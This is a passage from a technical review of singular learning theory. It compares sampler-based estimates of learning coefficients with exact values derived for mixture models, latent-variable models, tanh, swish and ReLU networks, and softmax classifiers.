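If |w| is larger than 1/√(εnβ), each step moves w farther from zero by a growing amount, and the chain diverges. Gaussian noise can in principle carry the chain past this limit from any point.

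A chain of realistic length may never explode. With n = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 1.2, while w typically stays within 0.04 of zero under the tempered posterior. The chain would have to move about 30 times farther from zero than usual before it exploded. The local estimate can therefore be good in this example even though global convergence fails.

Nobody has turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about neural networks. Convergence might be provable on a compact set of parameters, but the chains in the benchmark were not confined to one. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. Even a chain that never diverges may converge to the wrong answer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that an SGLD estimator with a constant step size is probably biased however long it runs, by an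 amount that depends on the step size.

### How much multiplicity matters

Part of the error in a benchmark may not be the sampler's fault. At finite n, perfect samples already give an estimate that is too low by about (m − 1)/log(nβ), and with a million data points the denominator is 11.2. In an equal-width DLN, m − 1 is at most N²/4 at a special parameter, whereas λ grows with the square of the width. The bias is therefore tiny in wide networks:

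| Network and target | λ | m | Predicted bias | Share of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 matrices of width 500, target zero | 64,065 | 401 | 36 | 0.06% |
| 5 matrices of width 5, target of rank 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.54 | 4.9% |
| 5 matrices of width 3, target zero | 3 | 7 | 0.54 | 18% |

The first two networks could occur in the benchmark's 100M and 10K classes, and the third is smaller than any in the benchmark. The formula is a leading-order approximation and tends to overstate the bias when m is large. In most networks of the 10K class, the bias is well below 1%. The bias can't explain why SGLD's estimates were too low at special points, especially since SGHMC and SGNHT sampled from the same kind of posterior without this problem.

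In a model with two parameters, the bias is easy to see. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates it exactly for K = u²v² with a Gaussian localising prior centred on the crossing. In the notation used here, perfect sampling gives

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

Cai ran SGLD with exact gradients at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1/4, starting slightly away from the crossing. Perfect sampling from that starting point would give 0.430. The chains averaged 0.398 over five trials, with a standard deviation of 0.042. That average is 20% below the true value of 0.5, but even perfect sampling would be 14% below it.

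For K = u², which has multiplicity 1, the same experiment gave 0.528, close to the 0.526 predicted from the finite step size alone. We can therefore separate the formula's errors from the sampler's in small models, but not in a 100-million-parameter DLN.

### Newer estimators and samplers

Cai's main proposal deals with noise in the measured loss. Multiplying by nβ magnifies any error in the baseline, so at nβ = 10,000 an error of 0.001 changes the estimate by 10. When Cai added noise to the losses and took the lowest noisy value in the chain as the baseline, the estimate for both toy models was about 11 instead of 0.5.

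Imai's estimator avoids the baseline by using the variance of the loss, but noise inflates the variance too, and the estimates were 6.8 for u² and 6.7 for u²v². Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several independent minibatches at each sampled parameter and subtracts the variance due to differences between them. This lowered the estimates to 0.58 and 0.43. The correction does not fix a chain that samples from the wrong distribution, and Cai did not test it on DLNs.

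Tuning remains a problem on other small networks. For a small squared-ReLU network, *Measuring Dead Directions* reports an SGLD estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 after a search over 25 combinations of settings, and 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from a different network. The exact coefficient is unknown, but a standard comparison between chains indicated that sampling with the carried-over settings had not converged. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, and no combination of settings helped.

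Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest combining preconditioning with momentum, since each improved on plain SGLD. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops another candidate, a sampler for Bayesian neural networks. Microcanonical samplers keep the total energy of the simulated particle fixed, and in theory random changes to the particle's direction do not alter the distribution they sample. Minibatch noise might then replace the noise that SGLD has to add, instead of distorting the result. The DLN benchmark would test this idea directly by showing whether the samples also have the right spread in flat directions.

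New exact values are also appearing faster than tests that use them. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives more local coefficients and lists testing the SGLD estimator against them as future work.

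## Gaussian mixtures and other hidden-variable models

A Gaussian mixture describes data from several bell-shaped groups when the group of each data point is unknown. Its parameters are the groups' means, sometimes their variances, and the mixing weights, which are non-negative and add up to one. A mixture with more components than the true distribution is singular for two reasons. A surplus component can have weight zero, so that its mean has no effect. It can also coincide with another component, so that the two can split their combined weight in any proportion.

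In mixtures, unlike in linear networks, the excess loss can be flatter than quadratic all along a smooth piece of the fibre. Small examples can be worked out by hand.

### One free mean

Write N(b, 1) for the normal distribution with mean b and variance one, and fit the model

(1 − a)N(0, 1) + aN(b, 1)

to data from N(0, 1). The model's density divided by the true density is 1 + a(e^(bx − b²/2) − 1). When this ratio is close to one, K is about half its average squared distance from one, which is ½a²(e^(b²) − 1). For bounded b, this lies between two multiples of a²b². The fibre is therefore the pair of crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0, and λ = 1/2 with m = 2.

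With flat priors on 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1, the finite-data bias is the same as for x²y².

### Two free means

Now let both means vary:

(1 − a)N(b₁, 1) + aN(b₂, 1).

Let x = (1 − a)b₁ + ab₂ be the overall mean and v = b₂ − b₁ the distance between the components. Under the model, the data have mean x and mean square 1 + x² + a(1 − a)v². Both must match the truth, which has mean 0 and mean square 1. Once they nearly match, the errors in all higher moments are at most a constant multiple of the errors in these two. K therefore lies between two multiples of

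x² + a²(1 − a)²v⁴.

For any fixed a strictly between 0 and 1, this has the form x² + y⁴, whose coefficient is 3/4. The fibre consists of three lines, and the LLC depends on the position:

| Point of the fibre | Half the Hessian's rank | Half-codimension | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means equal, both weights positive | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| One weight zero, means different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One weight zero, means equal | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

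The multiplicity is 1 in every row. In the last row, K is equivalent to x² + a²v⁴, whose second term is the function w₁²w₂⁴ from the earlier examples. The global coefficient is 3/4, and neither the half-codimension nor the Hessian's rank gives this value.

Finite data cause much less bias here. With a flat prior on the weight and on values of v between −1 and 1, perfect sampling at n = 10⁶ would give an estimate of about 0.74. If the true distribution is a mixture of two different Gaussians, the model is regular near the true parameters, and λ = 3/2.

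### More components

Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds for mixture models in 2003. For H components with one unknown parameter each and a truth with H₀ components, Drton and Plummer obtain the bound (H + H₀ − 1)/2 by subtracting the dimension of the fibre. They also derive a tighter bound from work by Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen:

λ ≤ (3H₀ + H − 2)/4.

Kurumadani proves the same bound for binomial mixtures, in which each component describes the number of successes in a fixed number of trials. His proof requires at least 2H₀ trials. The bound is exact if the parameter space excludes weights of zero. He notes that the bound agrees with the coefficients that Kenichiro Sato and Watanabe found for Poisson mixtures in 2019.

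For Gaussians in one dimension with a known common variance, there is a closed formula in Aoyagi (2019), *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*. The title refers to a kind of singularity that mixtures share with tanh networks. For a single true Gaussian the formula becomes

λ = (k² + k + 2H)/(4(k + 1)),

where k is the largest whole number with k² + k ≤ 2H. The multiplicity is 2 if the two sides are equal and 1 otherwise.

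However, Aoyagi's theorem lets a weight near zero take either sign, whereas the weights of a mixture cannot be negative. The difference matters, as a short argument shows that does not come from a published source. At least one component has weight 1/H or more. Call it component 1, and let c_i be the distance of component i's mean from its mean. The two-moment argument then makes K equivalent to

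x² + (a₂c₂² + … + a_Hc_H²)².

The terms in the bracket are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Each extra component adds 1/4 to the coefficient, which gives λ = (H + 1)/4 and m = 1.

| Components | Non-negative weights: λ (m) | Weights of either sign: λ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 (1) | 3/4 (1) |
| 3 | 1 (1) | 1 (2) |
| 4 | 5/4 (1) | 7/6 (1) |
| 6 | 7/4 (1) | 3/2 (2) |

The lower values in the right column come from parameters in which positive and negative weights cancel in the second moment. The left column is the appropriate one for testing an estimator on a mixture with four or more components. Its values equal the upper bound with H₀ = 1. Drton and Plummer did not expect that bound to be exact in general, but it is exact when there is a single true component.

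In higher dimensions, Aoyagi gives values for up to four components, again with weights of either sign. The argument for non-negative weights works in any number of dimensions D if the covariance matrix is known to be the identity. For one true Gaussian it gives

λ = D/2 + (H − 1) × min(1/2, D/4).

In three or more dimensions, each surplus component adds 1/2, because setting its weight to zero takes one condition, while matching its mean takes D. In two dimensions the two possibilities tie, and m = H.

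### Unknown variances

Unknown variances make the problem harder because a component's variance can compensate for a gap between the means. Suppose two components share an unknown variance and the truth is a single Gaussian. Moving the means apart widens the distribution, and reducing the shared variance narrows it again. The first remaining difference is skewness, which is proportional to v³. If s is the error in the total variance, K is equivalent to x² + s² + v⁶ wherever the weights are positive and unequal. The coefficient there is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 7/6, compared with a half-codimension of 3/2.

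At equal weights the skewness vanishes and the loss is even flatter, but this does not lower λ as long as the weight can vary. If the model fixes both weights at one half, λ falls to 9/8. These values come from direct calculation.

When each component has its own variance, only bounds are available. In 2017 Drton and Plummer noted that nobody had yet treated Gaussian mixtures with unknown variances explicitly. Their bound is (H + 2H₀ − 1)/2 for a model with H components when the true distribution has H₀. For two components and one true Gaussian, this gives 3/2, while half the parameter count is 5/2. They used these bounds in their criterion, sBIC, to choose the number of components for a well-known galaxy dataset. BIC favoured three to five components, while sBIC was highest at six and came closer to a full Bayesian analysis.

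### How the estimates compared with 3/4

Drton and Plummer checked the two-component values without sampling from the posterior. They generated 200 datasets at each of six sample sizes n from 50 to 100 and calculated each marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They estimated λ from the slope of the free energy against log n. The estimate was 1.49 for data from two well-separated Gaussians, where the exact value is 1.5, and 0.81 for data from a single Gaussian, where it is 0.75.

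Imai used the single-Gaussian case to test estimators that need only one or two sampling runs. He generated 1,000 datasets of each size and sampled the whole posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose distant moves and rejects some of them. For the two-temperature estimator, he ran separate chains at β = 1/log n and 2/log n. The next table gives the mean estimate, with the standard deviation across datasets in brackets.

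| Data points | Variance of the loss | Two temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.863 (0.154) |
| 100 | 0.817 (0.134) | 0.853 (0.154) |
| 200 | 0.807 (0.143) | 0.824 (0.148) |
| 500 | 0.787 (0.132) | 0.799 (0.129) |
| 1,000 | 0.764 (0.139) | 0.777 (0.137) |

The average error of the variance estimator falls from 11% to 2%. Its spread stays at about 18% of the true value, although the theory predicts that it will shrink by a quarter between 50 and 1,000 data points. Averaging over 100 simulated datasets reduced the spread to 0.013 and left the bias unchanged, but researchers can do this only when they can generate new data from the true distribution. An estimate from one real dataset could easily be 0.6 or 0.9.

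Imai also tried the shortcut that Watanabe used for reduced-rank regression, which reweights one chain instead of running a second. It gave 1.15 at n = 50 and 1.03 at n = 1,000. Imai suggests that the approximation causes this bias, but an error in the computation seems more likely. The reweighted estimate should approach the variance estimate as the two temperatures approach each other, but it rose to 1.54 at n = 50 when they were ten times closer together.

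The same variance estimator did worse on binomial mixtures with surplus components. Imai used 30 trials per observation, 10,000 observations and 100 datasets:

| Components in the model | True components | Exact λ or upper bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 7/4 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (bound) | 2.20 |

A correct value cannot exceed the tighter of the two published upper bounds, but Imai points out that most estimates lie between them. The estimates are therefore about 30% too high when the true distribution has one component and the model has three or four.

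The prior probably explains much of this error. Imai made it uniform over the whole log-odds scale, so it has infinite mass near success probabilities of 0 and 1. A surplus component with almost no weight can move there and barely change the likelihood. There, each surplus component adds 1/2 to the coefficient instead of 1/4, which would give 1.5 for three components and 2 for four. The estimates lie between these values and the correct ones, as they would if the chains sampled both regions.

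### What mixtures ask of a sampler

None of these tests used SGLD, and applying it to mixtures raises problems that linear networks do not have. The first is that SGLD's noise can push a mixture weight below zero, where the model is no longer a probability distribution.

In the mixture with two free means at n = 10⁶, a chain starts at equal means and a = 1/2. The curvature in the direction of the overall mean limits the step size to around 10⁻⁵. At that step size the chain needs roughly 500 steps to spread along the flat direction v, so the quartic term is easy to sample. But the loss hardly depends on a, so a drifts freely. After 10,000 steps its typical displacement is about 0.33, and in roughly one chain in eight a would be outside the interval from 0 to 1.

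Changing the parameter can remove the boundary, but it may also change λ. If a = s² and the prior is flat in s, the excess loss for one free mean becomes s⁴b², and λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Smooth invertible changes of parameters preserve λ, but squaring is not invertible at s = 0. The softmax function, which turns arbitrary numbers into positive weights, moves the boundary to infinity. It preserves the LLC wherever all the weights are positive, but excludes the points where a component has zero weight.

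The prior on the weights has a similar effect. Statisticians often use a Dirichlet prior, whose density near a = 0 is proportional to a^(φ−1) for some chosen φ. With two free means and one true Gaussian, the coefficient is

λ = 1/2 + min(φ/2, 1/4).

A flat prior has φ = 1 and gives a learning coefficient of 3/4, whereas φ = 0.1 gives 0.55. Published coefficients usually assume a prior density that is positive and finite everywhere, including at the boundary, so a test has to use such a prior.

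Label switching is a less serious problem. Exchanging two components along with their weights leaves the distribution unchanged, so if the model has exactly the true number of components H, the fibre consists of H! separate points. Bayesian statisticians worry about chains that visit only some of these points, but this is harmless for estimating λ because the LLC and the surrounding loss are the same at each one. When there are surplus components, however, exchanging labels can move a chain between different parts of a connected fibre, where the LLC may vary.

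The other limitation is size. A mixture with two free means has three parameters, so it can't show whether a sampler copes with thousands of directions of very different steepness. Fixing all the weights at 1/H helps with this and also removes the boundary. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* treats mixtures with constant weights in this way. For H components in D dimensions and a truth of N(0, I), the moment argument gives

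λ = (H + 1)D/4.

The fibre is then a single point, with every mean at zero, and the half-codimension is HD/2 for H components in D dimensions. A mixture of ten components in ten dimensions has λ = 27.5, while the half-codimension is 50 and half the Hessian's rank is 5. With a million data points, this kind of test should work for mixtures with up to a few hundred parameters. In larger mixtures, the tempered posterior spreads the means so far apart that higher moments affect the loss, and the estimator would no longer return λ even with perfect sampling.

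### Other models with hidden variables

Aoyagi lists exact values for several related models: her own for restricted Boltzmann machines, those of Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger for naive Bayesian networks, those of Piotr Zwiernik for trees with hidden variables, and those of Mathias Drton and others for Gaussian latent trees. The table gives one small case for each kind of model. The last column is the value λ would have in a regular model with the same number of parameters.

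| Model | Case | λ | m | Half the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial mixture | 2 components, 1 true | 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Naive Bayes | 2 classes, 8 binary items, truly independent | 9/2 | 1 | 17/2 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 3 visible units, 1 hidden, no biases, uniform truth | 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Gaussian latent tree | 1 hidden variable, 3 observed, truly independent | 9/4 | 1 | 3 |
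| Factor analysis | 6 variables, 2 factors, 1 true | 29/4 | 1 | 9 |
| Hidden Markov model | 2 states, 2 binary observations, truly independent | 1 | 2 | 5/2 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | positive 4 × 4 matrix of rank 2, 2 factors | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | 3 topics, 3 words, 3 documents with the same word frequencies | 5/2 | 1 | 6 |

The binomial, factor-analysis and matrix-factorisation values follow from published formulas. Direct calculation gives the others, with flat priors on all probabilities.

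A restricted Boltzmann machine connects observed binary units to hidden ones. With one hidden unit and no biases, the correlation between two visible units depends on the product of their weights. If the true distribution is uniform, K is equivalent to the sum of w_i²w_j² over all pairs of visible units. For three visible units, blowing up the origin gives a learning coefficient of 3/4, although the half-codimension is 1.

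The same sum appears in the Gaussian latent tree, in which one hidden variable causes all the correlations between the three observed variables. The sum contributes 3/4 to the learning coefficient and the three observed variances contribute 3/2, for a total of 9/4.

Naive Bayes, also called latent class analysis, assumes that the items are independent within each hidden class. Each mixture component has one parameter per item, so the prior on the class weights matters more than for a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture. Drton and Plummer show that with r items and a Dirichlet parameter φ, each surplus class adds at most min(φ/2, r/4) to λ. For two classes and eight truly independent items, raising φ from 1 to 4 raises λ from 9/2 to 6.

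A hidden Markov model is a mixture in which the hidden state changes from one observation to the next. For two observations, let x be the error in the overall frequency, v the difference between the two states' output probabilities, y the change in the states' frequencies between the observations, and g the dependence of the second state on the first. If both states are possible at the start, K is equivalent to x² + v²(y² + v²g²). The first term contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, and the second contributes 1/2 with multiplicity 2. Longer sequences add more conditions and need a separate calculation.

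Non-negative matrix factorisation behaves like reduced-rank regression when it has no surplus factors. With surplus factors, signs affect λ, as they do for mixtures. For example, if A and B are 2 × 2 matrices without negative entries and their true product is zero, the terms of the product can't cancel, so λ is 2, compared with 3/2 without the restriction.

Latent Dirichlet allocation represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. If the number of documents is fixed and the number of observed words grows, the model reduces to reduced-rank regression. Because probabilities add up to one, the numbers of distinct words and topics each fall by one, and one document serves as a reference for the others. With three documents, three distinct words and three topics, the reference document contributes (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the learning coefficient, and the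 reduced-rank regression network, with two units in every layer, contributes 3/2.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations between p observed variables with a smaller number k of hidden Gaussian factors. Each observed variable is a weighted sum of the factors plus its own noise, and the weights are called loadings. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that if the true covariance matrix has r factors, then

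λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4 and m = 1.

The formula requires a smooth, positive prior and a true matrix that is generic, meaning typical of matrices with r factors. It also requires k to be small enough for the model to restrict the covariance matrix. When k = r, the formula gives half the model's dimension, as in a regular model.

Drton and colleagues show that the genericity condition is necessary. For a generic one-factor matrix of three variables, the formula gives a λ of 3. But if the third variable has a loading of zero, K rises in only five directions (the three variances, the one nonzero covariance and the third loading), quadratically in each, so λ is 5/2.

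Apart from the Gaussian mixtures, only the binomial mixtures in the table appear to have been used to test an estimator. Factor analysis would be a good addition because it has no discrete components whose labels can be swapped, its loadings have no boundaries, and its formula holds for large models. With 1,000 truly independent variables and one surplus factor, λ is 750, while half the codimension is 999.5 and half the Hessian's rank at the point where all loadings are zero is 500. A chain that starts at that point should return 750, so an estimator that misjudged the flat directions would be easy to detect.

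## Small tanh networks and other nonlinear networks

A network with one hidden layer of tanh units is singular for almost the same algebraic reason as a Gaussian mixture. Its weights can take either sign, so it has none of the boundaries that make mixtures awkward to sample. With one input, one output and H hidden units, the network computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x)

and has d = 2H parameters. If the true function is zero, λ is known exactly for every H.

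### The equations of the fibre

Since tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, the coefficient of x^(2k+1) in f is a nonzero constant times

p_k = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + … + a_H b_H^(2k+1).

The network computes zero exactly when every p_k is zero, and it is enough for the first H of them to be zero. This is because b₁², …, b_H² are all roots of one polynomial of degree H, so their powers from H upward can be written in terms of lower powers, and every later p_k is a combination of p₀, …, p_(H−1). The excess loss K is therefore equivalent to p₀² + … + p_(H−1)².

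A Vandermonde matrix is one whose entries are successive powers of a list of numbers. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, calls the zeros of systems with this structure Vandermonde matrix-type singularities. The powers are 1, 3, 5, … for tanh and 1, 2, 3, … for Gaussian mixtures with known variance.

A hidden unit has no effect if a_j = 0 or b_j = 0, and units whose b's agree up to sign can cancel one another. Each way of combining the units to give zero imposes H independent conditions, so every component of the fibre has half-codimension H/2.

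### The exact coefficient

The learning coefficient is

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. The multiplicity m is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. Aoyagi and Watanabe, in *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation* (2005), studied these networks, and the formula is the case of one output and a zero target in a more general theorem that Aoyagi restates in her 2010 paper.

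| Hidden units H | λ | m | Half-codimension | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

When H is a perfect square, λ is √H/2, so a network with 100 hidden units has a coefficient of 5, the same as a regular model with ten parameters.

For H = 1 the only condition is ab = 0, so K is equivalent to a²b², which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) plots the posterior of this two-parameter network. With 5,000 data points the posterior is still far from Gaussian, even when the true parameter is away from the point where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

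### Two hidden units

For H = 2 the conditions are a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0. Subtracting b₁² times the first expression from the second leaves a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²), so K is equivalent to

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + a₂²b₂²(b₂² − b₁²)².

Consider a point where b₁ = b₂ = 0 and where a₁ and a₂ are nonzero and differ in size. Near it, u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ can replace b₁ as a coordinate. Where u = 0, b₁ equals −a₂b₂/a₁, and the other expression becomes a nonzero constant times b₂³. K is therefore equivalent to

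u² + b₂⁶,

and the LLC is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

To cover the remaining points with b₁ = b₂ = 0, including the origin, blow up this plane. Put b₁ = v and b₂ = vc, and write s = a₁ + ca₂ and g = a₂c(c² − 1). Then K is equivalent to v²(s² + v⁴g²), with Jacobian |v|. Substituting s = v²t turns this into

v⁶(t² + g²), with Jacobian |v|³.

The ratio for v is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. The factor t² + g² has a coefficient of at least 1, so, by the product rule, it does not lower the result. The other charts give ratios of 2/3, 3/4 and 1, and exchanging b₁ and b₂ covers the directions this substitution misses. Away from the plane, the LLC is 1, so the global coefficient is 2/3 with m = 1.

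| Point of the fibre | Half the Hessian's rank | Half-codimension | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both b's zero, a's nonzero and different in size | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both a's zero, b's nonzero and different in size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₁ = b₂ ≠ 0 and a₁ = −a₂ ≠ 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₁ = b₂ ≠ 0 and both a's zero | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four weights zero | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The points in the first row lie on a smooth piece of the fibre, but K grows only as the sixth power of the distance in one of the two directions away from it. Linear networks have no such points, because their coefficients always equal half a codimension.

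### Where the general formula comes from

The same scaling explains the formula for any H. Let all the b's shrink together, with b_j = vc_j, which gives a Jacobian of v^(H−1). Each p_k is then v^(2k+1) times an expression q_k in the a's and c's. Now make the first i of these expressions small as well, with q_k of order v^(2(i−k)), so that every p_k is of order v^(2i+1) or smaller. This multiplies the Jacobian by v^(i(i+1)), and K is proportional to v^(4i+2). The ratio is

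(H + i(i+1))/(4i + 2).

Going from i − 1 to i lowers the ratio exactly when H > i². The two ratios are equal when H = i², which is why the multiplicity is 2 when H is a perfect square. The scaling argument alone proves only an upper bound on the learning coefficient, since another chart might give a smaller ratio. Aoyagi's resolution shows that none does.

### Several outputs and nonzero targets

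With M outputs and a zero target, Aoyagi's theorem gives

λ = (H + M(i² + i))/(4i + 2),

where i is now the largest whole number with Mi² ≤ H. If there are fewer hidden units than outputs, i is zero and λ is H/2, the half-codimension of the part of the fibre where all the b's vanish.

If the true function has hidden units, the local coefficient is a sum over groups of units. Units with b = 0 form one group, and units that share the same nonzero b up to sign form each of the other groups. The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient over all ways of distributing the units among the groups.

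Suppose the target is tanh(x) and the network has two hidden units. If one unit matches the target and the other is inactive, the LLC is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. If both units have b = 1 and their a's add up to 1, K is equivalent to s² + u² + y⁴, where y is the difference between the b's, and the LLC is 5/4. The power of y is 4 here instead of 6 because tanh generally has a nonzero second derivative away from zero.

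| Hidden units | λ for a zero target | λ for the target tanh(x) | Half-codimension for tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/3 | 5/2 |

In all these cases, the lowest LLC is at points where the surplus units duplicate the true unit. Kurumadani shows that, with one output, this holds for up to nine surplus units. With more than nine, the lowest LLC is at points where the surplus units have zero weights.

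### Upper bounds for other analytic activations

Kurumadani's 2026 formula bounds the LLC of a network with one hidden layer for any non-polynomial analytic activation that is zero at zero. It requires the true network's hidden units to be distinct and the input distribution to be suitably continuous.

At the point where all the weights of the surplus units are zero, 2λ is at most the rank of the Fisher information matrix plus a count of terms. There is one term for each combination of an output and a monomial in the inputs whose degree appears as a power in the activation's Taylor series. The count takes terms in order of increasing degree, subject to two limits: the degrees sum to at most the number of input weights of the surplus units, and the count is at most the number of their output weights. If a whole term would exceed the limit on the sum of degrees, the count includes only the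 fraction of it that fits.

For two tanh units with one input and a zero target, the upper bound on 2λ is the largest value of y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + … subject to y₁ + 3y₂ + 5y₃ + … ≤ 2, with each yᵢ between 0 and 1. The maximum is at y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1/3, with every other yᵢ equal to 0. This gives 2λ ≤ 4/3, which is the exact value.

Kurumadani considers four tanh units with the target tanh(x). The rank is 2 and the budget of 3 covers 5/3 items, so λ ≤ (2 + 5/3)/2 = 11/6. At the point where the surplus units duplicate the true one, successive items use 2, 3, 4 and so on from the budget. The budget then covers only 4/3 items, which lowers the bound to 5/3. For tanh with one input, the smaller of the two bounds always equals Aoyagi's exact coefficient.

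The powers in the Taylor series make a difference. Swish, which is x/(1 + e^(−x)), has the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and so does GELU, a similar activation common in transformers. Because the second power costs only 2, the bounds for a zero target and one input are higher than the tanh values:

| Hidden units | Tanh, exact | Swish or GELU, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1 |
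| 4 | 1 | 9/8 |

The swish bound is exact for two units. The blow-up used for tanh, with v² in place of v⁴ inside the bracket, gives 3/4.

### More than one input

For tanh networks with two or more inputs, theorems generally give upper bounds rather than exact values. Aoyagi's 2010 paper gives one set of these bounds, which she conjectured to be exact. Reduced-rank regression provides a lower bound, because K includes the squared entries of the product of the two weight matrices. The table compares the upper and lower bounds for two inputs, two outputs and a zero target. This comparison is not from a published source.

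| Hidden units | Lower bound from the linear network | Aoyagi's 2010 bound | Kurumadani's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 5/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8/3 |

Only the first row determines λ. With four hidden units, Kurumadani's bound is below Aoyagi's, so her conjecture is false in that case. He notes that his bounds are consistent with those she published in 2013.

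With two hidden units, Kurumadani's bound is weaker. His argument uses typical directions for the first-layer weights and leaves out directions where a rank condition fails. If both weight matrices have rank one, making the linear part of the network vanish takes only three conditions instead of four. Scaling the four first-layer weights by v and these three conditions by v² makes K fall as v⁶, so the ratio is (4 + 3 × 2)/6 = 5/3.

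Kurumadani points out the same weakness in the linear case. For a two-layer linear network with d units in every layer, d even and a zero target, his bound is d²/2, but the exact coefficient is 3d²/8. He proves that the bound is exact if the rank condition holds in every direction, and leaves directions where it fails for future work. These bounds can only rule out estimates that are above them.

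### ReLU networks and the loss of analyticity

The ReLU function is zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones. Because it has a kink at zero, K need not be analytic, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* notes that, strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no RLCT. Without analyticity, Hironaka's theorem does not guarantee a resolution, so Watanabe's volume law does not follow from it. One can still define λ by the rate at which volume shrinks, but this λ can behave in ways that are impossible for analytic losses.

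For example, suppose a single unit a·ReLU(bx + c) has inputs between −1 and 1 and a zero target. If c is less than −|b|, the unit is off for every input and stays off under small changes to a, b and c, so K is zero on an open set of parameters. The volume V(ε) therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, and λ = 0. An analytic K on a connected parameter space cannot be zero on an open set unless it is zero everywhere.

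Aoyagi (2025) calculates coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the input space into regions. Within each region the same units are active, so the network is linear. After removing the units that never activate, she obtains λ as a sum of reduced-rank regression values, one for each group of hidden units. The biases count as one extra input.

The difficulty is that the regions move when the weights change. Suppose the target is ReLU(x), and two active units share the work, each with its kink at zero. Treating them as one linear group gives an LLC of 1, and treating them as two groups gives 2. Neither is correct if there are data near the kink, as a short calculation shows that is not taken from a published source. Two conditions make the network match the target far from zero. If the kinks then separate by a distance δ, the remaining error is a triangular bump with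 height and width proportional to δ. Its average square is proportional to |δ|³, so K is equivalent to

s² + u² + |δ|³,

and the LLC is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. The region formula is safe when the inputs stay away from the kinks. Otherwise it needs a check like this one before anyone uses it to score an estimator.

Inactive units also give a simple upper bound on λ for deep ReLU networks with biases and bounded inputs. If a unit is off for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights only have to satisfy an inequality. λ is therefore at most half the number of parameters in a subnetwork of the same depth that computes the true function, however wide the full network is. Nagayasu and Watanabe analyse the free energy of oversized networks in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023). According to *Upper Bound of Bayesian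 Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), they have also studied convolutional networks with skip connections, and Tanaka and Watanabe published an analysis of swish networks in 2020.

### Softmax outputs

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns M outputs into probabilities. Adding the same number to every output does not change the probabilities, so only the M − 1 differences between outputs matter. Aoyagi proves that the error in the softmax probabilities is of the same order as the error in these differences. The learning coefficient is therefore the same as for a regression network that outputs the differences.

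Aoyagi states the result for squared error between probabilities. It also holds for cross-entropy loss if all the true probabilities are positive, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is then equivalent to the squared error near the truth. A tanh classifier with one input and two classes therefore has the same exact coefficients as the one-output network, including 2/3 for a network with two hidden units when the true class probabilities are equal. This is useful because language models are also trained with cross-entropy, whereas most exact benchmarks use squared error.

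### Tests of estimators

No published test seems to compare a λ estimator with the exact coefficients of tanh networks. However, Aoyagi reports that Nagata and Watanabe used her exact values to analyse the precision of Markov chain Monte Carlo and to set temperatures for exchange Monte Carlo, in which chains at different temperatures swap states.

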